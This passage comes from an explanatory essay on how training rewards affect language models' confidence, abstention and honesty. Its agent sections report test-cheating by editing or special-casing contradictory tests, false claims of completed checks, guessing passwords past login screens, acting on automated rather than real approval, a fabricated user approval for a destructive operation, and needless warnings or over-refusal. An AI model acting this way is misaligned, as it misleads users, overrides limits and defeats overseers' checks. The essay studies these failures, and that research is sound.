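Leng and colleagues also ran an experiment that can isolate the reward's effect. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned only from example answers and trained copies of it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. No prompt in the first run asked for a confidence score, while a quarter of the single-turn prompts in the other runs did.

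One of these runs used the original reward model. Another used a corrected version, trained further to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The last run kept the original reward model but adjusted its scores by a formula. The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the models answered without reasoning first. The last column is the probability that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 50 per cent is no better than chance.

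| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.8% | 0.21 | 59% |
| PPO, confidence not requested | 76.4% | 0.17 | 58% |
| PPO, confidence requested, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.22 | 51% |
| PPO, confidence requested, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 56% |
| PPO, confidence requested, adjusted scores | 77.0% | 0.05 | 58% |

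The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model cut the calibration error almost in half with little change in accuracy, and reduced the error on all six test sets when the models answered directly. This is good evidence that the original reward model's bias toward high stated confidence made the trained model overconfident. If the trained model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about its accuracy plus its calibration error, or 99.7 per cent.

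The second row is a case of neglect. The reward couldn't act directly on stated confidence because the model didn't state any during training. By the same calculation, average confidence went from about 93 to 94 per cent, close to the earlier prediction that a report that doesn't affect the reward will stay roughly as previous training left it. The calibration error fell because the model got more questions right.

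Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are more mixed than their summary, which says it makes calibration worse. With Llama 3 8B, calibration error was lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. With their other model, Mistral-7B, it was usually higher, but by less than 0.02. Lower error didn't always mean more useful confidence. On a set of school maths problems that Llama solved step by step, PPO raised accuracy from 55 to 74 per cent and cut calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26, but a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent before.

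The formula in the last row compares each answer's reward with a running average of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the average reward is 1, an answer with a reward of 1.5 gets 1.9 when the model states 90 per cent confidence and 1.1 when it states 10 per cent. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.9 at 10 per cent. The model therefore earns more by being confident about good answers and doubtful about bad ones. But the adjustment changes linearly with confidence, so in theory the best strategy is to state either 0 or 100 per cent. Even a model that expects its answer to be only slightly better than average would do best to state 100 per cent.

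Fixing the reward also did little to help the models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. When they answered directly, they gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one between 49 and 61 per cent of the time across the six test sets. The improvement came mostly from lower confidence overall.

### Abstention after reasoning training

Reasoning models learn to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by training on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training affects a model's willingness to abstain. The researchers gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The researchers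 also made unanswerable maths problems by deleting everything except the final question.

The main measure, recall, is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The definition of abstention is broad enough to include an answer with a clear caveat. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

Reasoning training reduced abstention recall by an average of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models. Recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.46 for a version trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. It was 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it.

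Neither pair directly tests the effect of a reward, because both reasoning models learned by imitating examples. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, so its outputs may have passed on habits that a reward created. But a model that sees thousands of worked solutions and hardly any problems without one will learn to expect a solution even without a reward. This simpler explanation for the fall in recall is the better one.

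Kirichenko and colleagues do have a more direct test of rewards. The Tülu 3 project published its models after each stage of training, including a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths and on instructions that a program can check. Average recall changed as follows:

| After this stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.44 | 0.49 |
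| Example answers | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR degrades abstention, but the average loss is only one or two percentage points, compared with 20 and 28 points in the imitation pairs. The judge also gets about one response in eight wrong. A penalty could explain the loss, since abstaining on a maths problem with a known answer earns nothing, but these figures are weak evidence for that explanation.

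The preference stage raised recall by 10 points at both model sizes. This is surprising if raters penalise hedging, and it shows that a general bias against hedges doesn't have to reduce abstention where abstention is the best response. The raters may well have preferred responses that pointed out a false premise to those that accepted it. Post-training did lower recall on one kind of question, those that lacked a necessary detail. In the smaller model, recall on these dropped sharply when the model learned from example answers, before any reward was involved. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained few such questions.

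The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers, which were frequently definite despite these doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), its accuracy improved, but its abstention got worse or stayed about the same. Results for OpenAI's o1 were less consistent. On science questions with the context removed, its abstention recall was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

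Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when the prompt was changed to tell them to answer "I don't know" if there was too little evidence and to question mistaken assumptions. Some failures to abstain therefore depend on how a model interprets what the user wants, which a developer can influence without retraining the model.

### Training on problems that all have answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found a much larger effect of reinforcement learning. They trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earned 0. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

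The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable maths word problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 per cent of them before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The other models also declined less often, and three of the four ended at 1 per cent or below.

Here a penalty is the best explanation for the lost abstentions. By the formula used earlier, if a model abstains 30 per cent of the time on a problem that it solves in half of its attempts, the push on its tendency to abstain is

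0.3 × 0.7 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.105

This training did not include the unanswerable problems, so the reward never penalised abstaining on them. The habit of answering must have spread from the solvable problems. The theory allowed for this spillover but gave no way to measure it.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10 per cent of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to write these versions by removing key information, making it ambiguous or adding an impossible condition. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training, then the result with the unanswerable problems.

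| Model | Declined unanswerable maths problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training mix made three of the models decline to answer more often than they had before reward training. The smallest model declined most of the time only when such problems made up 30 per cent of the mix, perhaps because it wrote "I don't know" so rarely at first that training had little to reinforce.

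The high rates of abstention, together with the small losses of accuracy, show that the models had learned to recognise unanswerable maths problems, not to decline everything. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of the answerable problems and estimates that a given problem has probability u of being unanswerable. Abstaining earns an average reward of u and answering earns 0.7 × (1 − u), so abstaining is better only when u is above 41 per cent. A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would put u at 10 per cent and answer everything.

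The results on factual questions are harder to interpret, because all of them were unanswerable and the only answerable questions in the test were maths problems. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that wasn't a maths problem would have got a perfect score. Shi and colleagues instead take the results as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

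There is also little reason to expect this reward to make a model admit ignorance. It rewards the model for noticing that a question has no answer, but on solvable problems it still favours a guess over "I don't know". Accuracy also dropped somewhat on harder problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 57 to 50 per cent on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, although that test has only 40 questions.

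Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect in Shi and colleagues' study than on Tülu 3, and it isn't obvious why. Different definitions of abstention probably explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the space for the final answer, while *AbstentionBench* also accepts caveats, corrections and requests for more information. A model that explained what was missing but still gave a number would not count as abstaining under Shi and colleagues' definition, but might under the benchmark's. Shi and colleagues also trained only on maths problems, whereas Tülu 3's last stage included other tasks, so how much a reward reduces abstention may depend heavily on what else is in the training mix.

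### What a hallucination rate measures

Developers don't publish most of their training rewards, so outsiders can only compare the finished versions of the largest models. They often compare hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark. This rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so it measures what the model does when it lacks the right answer.

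In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Grok 4 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64 per cent and GPT-5's was 81 per cent. Multiplying each rate by the 61 per cent of questions that the model didn't get right shows that Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39 per cent of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49 per cent. The same calculation works for GPT-5.5's April 2026 figures.

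| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither, mostly declined | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% |

GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Grok 4 because it declined less often. GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate of the three but the fewest wrong answers. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong, but it guesses at nearly all of the rest instead of declining. Someone choosing a model for general questions might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5 to Grok 4, but Grok 4 more often declines when it lacks the answer, which matters to users who need that warning.

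Other models know less but have low hallucination rates. The paper lists Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B among them, and suggests that such models could suit systems that pass difficult questions on to a search tool. Neither a model's knowledge nor its willingness to abstain reliably predicts the other. *AbstentionBench* found that size made little difference to abstention either, with recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68 for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

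A model may hallucinate often because its training penalised abstention, because its training examples contained few admissions of ignorance, or because its developer decided that users would rather have a guess. The benchmark can't distinguish between these causes. Shi and colleagues could attribute the change in their models to training because they could compare each model before and after it. Only the developers of the commercial models can make that comparison for theirs.

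## Whether agents at work say that something is wrong

An agent that spends an hour on a task has more to report than a model that answers one question. The tests may contradict the instructions, a tool may have failed halfway, or the request may have two reasonable readings. Reporting such a problem can save the user from a bad result, even if the agent also delivers the work.

### Stopping to ask

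Suppose the bug report doesn't specify how the program should handle empty files, and the coding agent has a 60 per cent chance of guessing what the hidden tests require. If nobody in the training environment answers questions, an agent that stops to ask leaves the bug in place and scores 0. For an agent that asks 20 per cent of the time, the policy-gradient formula puts the push on its tendency to ask at

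0.2 × 0.8 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.096

Now let the developer add a simulated user whose answer raises the chance of passing to 90 per cent. The push becomes

0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = +0.048

In both cases, a passing patch earns a reward of 1. Asking a question is a losing move in the first case because no one is there to reply. An agent trained mostly in environments like that may keep guessing in jobs where a person is available.

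Anthropic found a similar problem in its own training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. A small fraction of the model's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen for which it had no password. The reward favoured runs that guessed a password or got round the screen, so a model that only reported the missing password would have received less reward. When Anthropic tested its models on login screens in other environments, every model tried to get in without a password in every run.

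Anthropic concludes that the behaviour had spread from training. That is plausible, but the test had no comparison model trained without those tasks, and a model might try obvious passwords even without that training. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half either rewarded shortcuts or made them possible, and removed those environments from future training runs.

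### Checking, and claiming to have checked

Checking is the clearest example of work that gets crowded out. In the earlier example, the agent passed the hidden tests 70 per cent of the time if it spent its last steps on the patch, and 60 per cent if it spent them testing very large files, which the hidden tests don't cover.

Suppose the developer also scores the agent's final message with a reward model, which adds 0.05 to the reward if the message says that large files work.

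| What the agent does | What it tells the user | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the patch | Nothing about large files | 0.70 |
| Improves the patch | "I did not check large files" | 0.70 |
| Checks large files | "I checked large files" | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 |
| Improves the patch | "I checked large files" | 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75 |

Falsely claiming to have run the check earns the highest reward. A developer can prevent this by comparing the agent's message with the log of commands, which shows whether the agent ran the check. But if false claims earn nothing extra, the agent still does best by skipping the check, whether or not it admits this. To get large files checked, the developer must add a reward for checking them that exceeds the 0.10 the agent loses by doing so. Penalties for false claims can therefore make an agent's messages accurate without making its work more careful.

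### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what agents do when the tests are wrong. The researchers took 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming exercises, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude Sonnet 4 make two versions of each task, with the tests altered so that no correct program could pass. In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong result, such as 3 where the task description implies 2. In the conflicting version, the tests require both the right and the wrong result. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original correct patch and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task where either one passed.

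The agents could read and edit the tests, submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. Their instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that passed a task had therefore broken its instructions, usually by changing the tests or writing code that treated them as a special case. Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks passed the "cheating rate".

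GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which are shorter and which the agents attempted without tools. Zhong and colleagues found that agents generally cheated more when they had more elaborate tools, and suspect that this is because developers mostly train models with tools. More capable models also tended to cheat more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

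These models are from 2025, and later ones seem to do somewhat better. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent of them and Mythos Preview on 37.5 per cent. With an instruction against cheating, the rates fell to 37.5 and 20 per cent respectively.

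A cheating rate does not quite measure how often agents keep quiet about a problem. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke the specification by reversing a test, but left a comment explaining why it thought the test was mistaken. The benchmark counts this as cheating, even though it tells the user more than an agent that fails ten times without cheating and never mentions that the tests contradict the task. The benchmark counts that agent's behaviour as good.

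### Why agents carry on

An agent may fail to report a problem because it lacks the ability to do the task, doesn't notice that anything is wrong, or thinks its instructions require it to finish. None of these explanations involves a reluctance to report.

Lack of ability doesn't explain much of the cheating. Nobody could complete these tasks legitimately, and agents cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. If they cheated because the work was too hard for them, one would expect the reverse. This evidence isn't decisive, however, because a hard task also takes longer to understand, which leaves less time to find a shortcut.

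Zhong and colleagues found that the prompt affected how often agents cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. When it only told the agent to implement the description and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. Both rates were still above 85 per cent when the prompt also ordered them to pass all the tests, so the models did not need that order to prioritise the tests over the description. But when the prompt told them to examine the tests critically and to stop if they found a flaw, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent. The wording made no significant difference to their scores on the original problems.

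The strict prompt had much less effect on the longer SWE-bench tasks. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent. Agents were told to stop if they found a flaw, but were then shown the failed tests and made to carry on for a fixed number of turns, which may partly explain the smaller effect. Allowing several submissions with this feedback raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

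The researchers let agents that found an error in the task submit a short code asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent.

This is the best evidence against the explanation that the agents hadn't noticed the problem. GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the faulty tasks once it could do something about them. The new option may also have made the model look harder for errors. It probably didn't make the model give up indiscriminately, because success on the original tasks fell only slightly.

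Having a way out helped Claude Opus 4.1 far less, and the model may well have failed to notice that something was wrong. In one task, the agent had to replace two outdated database settings, but the altered test still expected an old one. Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and said this preserved compatibility with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

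GPT-5's higher rate on the one-off tasks also fits this explanation. An agent might take a single odd test as a correction to the description, but when two tests contradict each other, at least one is plainly wrong. However, a single wrong test is also easier to pass, so the difference doesn't show that the explanation is right.

Developers can also reduce cheating by restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Hiding tests also prevents agents from reporting faulty ones. Making the tests read-only restored the lost performance and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still write code to fit them. These measures resemble the office ban on personal calls in Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, which removes a tempting activity without giving anyone a reason to do the neglected work.

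None of these experiments varied the reward used in training. They show that many agents try to satisfy the tests by default, and that a prompt or a way to exit the task can change this. Rewarding agents for passing tests would produce this default, but so could training them to imitate examples in which the tests were always right.

### What the developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on whether their agents misreport their work. The companies produce these figures themselves, mostly using their own models as judges, and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

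During training, Anthropic uses a classifier to look for episodes where the model's final report contradicts what it did. Anthropic calls this "lying about its own work", but a contradiction could also be an honest mistake at the end of a long session. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher than the measured one.

Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first uses coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counts misleading final messages, such as false claims to have finished something, verified it or left it running in the background. The second requires a search tool that isn't available, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that.

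| Developer | What the measure counts | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Final report contradicts the model's actions | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.59% | Claude Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |
| OpenAI | Misleading final message on a coding task | GPT-5.6 Sol: four times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | No mention that the search tool was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: ten times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |

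The search test comes closest to ruling out lack of ability, because the model only has to say that it couldn't search. But the model could still lose track of the failure. The ratios don't show how often Astra misleads users, since a fourfold drop could be from 40 to 10 per cent or from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. OpenAI ran both tests at maximum reasoning effort and without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this kind of deception.

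Absolute rates of false reporting depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's final report contradicted its actions in 0.46 per cent of the training episodes that Anthropic compared. Yet Digital Applied (2026), a company blog post about Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that the same model summarised code dishonestly 65.2 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5. A user cannot predict from either of Sonnet 4.6's rates how often it will give a false summary in ordinary work.

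Anthropic also runs an audit in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a third scores the results. Two of its measures separate false statements from silence:

- A false completion claim says that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not.
- A failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour leaves out something important about the model's own earlier actions.

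Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models, but its rate of failing to disclose information was broadly similar to that of other recent models. One possible reason is that a developer can check a false claim against the log and penalise it, while an omission is a problem only if the user would have wanted to know. That is harder to judge, so a reward is more likely to leave omissions out. Mythos 5.1 also abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so improving one form of honesty doesn't guarantee that another will improve.

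To get evidence closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models and had a monitor label the results. The monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 19.46 per cent of tasks for Sol and 13.62 per cent for Astra. OpenAI says that most misbehaviour is minor, such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success, and that flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both became less common.

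However, the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the decline may therefore come from uncertainty that the monitor could no longer detect. This problem affects the two tests of final messages less, because they measure what the model tells the user.

It's also unclear what produced the improvements. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi noted that an earlier Anthropic model showed better honesty in agentic work but weaker resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page). He thinks Anthropic probably removed some training against such attacks because that training encouraged dishonesty. This is one observer's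 guess, but if it's right, it would be a case of spillover, and Anthropic would have given up some measurable resistance to attacks for more honest reports.

### Asking without waiting for an answer

An agent may ask for permission and then act without it. In tests reported by OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the obvious approaches had already failed. Astra tried to get the user's permission for certain actions in 81 per cent of cases. In 27 per cent, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages in reply, sometimes recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently with a real user.

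Anthropic describes a related failure during its own internal use of Fable 5.1. The model needed the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation that would have freed computing capacity for an experiment, and it made up a quotation from the user giving that approval. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the individual model outputs it monitored. A developer who rewarded agents for every request for approval would have missed both failures, because the reward would not depend on whether the agent waited for a reply.

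Clear rules about when to ask can help. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and misleadingly similar files. It ran the tests with and without a policy on when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for Sol and from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra.

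### Questions that improve the work

Asking questions can also raise the task score. *ClarifyGPT*, as summarised in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), found that prompting GPT-3-generation models to ask a question when uncertain could increase their success at coding tasks. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a question is worth asking if the answer makes the patch more likely to pass. But *ClarifyGPT* only changed the prompt, so it can't show what happens when training rewards questions.

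During training, if questions carry no penalty and somebody always answers them, a reward for passed tests favours any question that helps at all, even one that raises the chance of passing from 60 to 61 per cent. The developer can fix this by deducting a penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent does best to ask about empty files, where the answer raises the expected reward by 0.30, and to guess where an answer would raise it by only 0.01. The right penalty depends on how much the user minds being interrupted, which the tests don't measure. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train agents to ask better questions about incomplete software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users.

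*CONTRA* (2026) uses no training. It generates possible questions about a coding task and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, which it checks partly by running code. It then uses the conversation so far to decide which questions the user still needs to answer. This improved the F1 scores of four coding agents. F1 combines how many of the needed items a system finds with how many of its choices are correct, so an agent that asked about everything or nothing would score badly.

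An agent can also raise a question without stopping work. A version of *CONTRA* for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, lists the choices the request left open, along with the alternatives, for the developer to review. The coding agent could likewise deliver its patch with a note that it had guessed about empty files. The user would have the patch and could correct the guess, but would have to redo some work if it was wrong. Stopping to ask makes more sense when the action is hard to reverse or when hours of later work depend on the answer.

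### Needless warnings

An agent that flags everything never hides a problem, but its warnings are of little use. Suppose 50 patches in 1,000 have a serious hidden fault, and the agent warns about 90 per cent of the faulty patches and 20 per cent of the sound ones. It gives 45 justified warnings and 190 needless ones, so only 19 per cent of its warnings are justified. If each warning takes ten minutes to investigate, the user spends about 52 minutes for every fault found. Cutting needless warnings to 5 per cent of the sound patches would reduce this to about 21 minutes. A user who finds that four warnings in five are false may also stop reading them and miss the justified ones.

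Few of the measures above would detect this. OpenAI reports how often harmful outcomes occurred with and without its confirmation policy but not how often the agents asked for approval unnecessarily, so an agent that asked before every click would get an excellent score. Similarly, an agent that reported every *ImpossibleBench* task as faulty would have a cheating rate of zero. Zhong and colleagues could detect such an agent because they also offered the exit on the original tasks, where a needless report ends the run and forfeits the solution. The small drop in success on those tasks directly measures the work lost to needless reports, but not the time people spend dealing with them. *CONTRA* likewise doesn't measure how its questions affect developers' effort, leaving that to future work.

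Developers track excessive caution in conversation. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats to its answers. Anthropic scores its models on "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Mythos 5.1 did worse on this than Mythos 5. These measures concern tone and sensitive subjects more than faults in the work, so a model could improve on them and still give users too many warnings about its code.

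## Paying for accurate confidence with scoring rules

The usual reward doesn't depend on the coding agent's stated confidence. A developer can change this by scoring that confidence against the outcome, using a formula that gives the highest average reward when the model states the true probability. Statisticians call such formulas proper scoring rules, and several research groups now use them as training rewards.

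### Why the Brier score favours honest confidence

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. Stating p therefore gives the lowest expected error, which is what "proper" means.

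The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap between q and the outcome, its average would be p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would minimise its average penalty by stating 100 per cent.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training reward from the Brier score and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

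reward = c − (q − c)²

Using the result above, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For a patch with a 60 per cent chance of being right, it works out as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is also higher for a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero and an average reward of 0.25. If it can sort its answers into two equal groups, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and reports those percentages as its confidence, its average reward rises to 0.34, the mean of 0.64 and 0.04.

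Training with RLCR is like training on the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, with every confidence threshold included at once. Suppose a question has a confidence threshold t, and a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. A model with confidence q should answer whenever t is below q. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then cq − q²/2, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is half the RLCR reward.

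### Why the logarithmic score can pay for wrong answers

A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score without the bonus for correctness, it soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The bonus closes the loophole for the Brier score. With honest confidence the expected reward is p², so a better answer always earns more. This isn't true of every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which is just as proper, adds ln q to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. A model that states its confidence honestly then expects

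p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right (p) | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic score, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward when its chance of being correct is below about 65 per cent, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a reward of zero. When the chance is below 27 per cent, making the answer slightly more likely to be correct lowers the expected reward.

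Damani and colleagues found that to avoid this, the penalty after a right answer must not exceed the penalty after a wrong one by more than the bonus for being right, at any stated confidence p. For the Brier score, the difference between the penalties is 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough. A developer could still use the logarithmic score safely by limiting the confidence the model can state. If confidence must stay between 1 and 99 per cent, a bonus of about 4.6 is enough.

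To test whether a model would learn to use the loophole during training, they built a task in which it has to predict which of five options a random process will pick next. The model sees at most five earlier picks, so it can seldom be very sure. The prompt also allows it to answer −1, which is always wrong, with confidence 0. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the Brier rule and another with the logarithmic rule. The Brier copy picked the right option 34.4 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. The logarithmic copy answered −1 almost every time, so it had an accuracy of zero and a perfect calibration score.

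On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 for the Brier version, and its calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.03. Damani and colleagues think the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt probably mattered too, since it explicitly offered the wrong answer. A model answering a factual question will rarely write a deliberate mistake and label it as one, so training has little of that behaviour to reinforce.

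### RLCR compared with a reward for correctness

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of questions. The first set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. The second set had 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The researchers rewarded the comparison models only for correctness and asked them to state their confidence only during testing. The last column below shows how often a model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one.

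| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |
| Maths | Maths | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 47% |
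| Maths | Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 67% |
| Maths | Five other datasets | Correctness | 52.5% | 0.49 | 52% |
| Maths | Five other datasets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 60% |

RLCR reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point on the kind of question used in training, and it made stated confidence far more accurate. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, both models named the wrong person, but the model rewarded only for correctness stated 100 per cent confidence and the RLCR model stated 25 per cent.

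The correctness reward also seems to have made the model's confidence less accurate. On the six other datasets, the trained model's accuracy was almost the same as the starting model's 53.3 per cent, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 93 per cent to almost 100. This looks like a side effect, because the model never stated its confidence during training, so the reward could not act on it directly.

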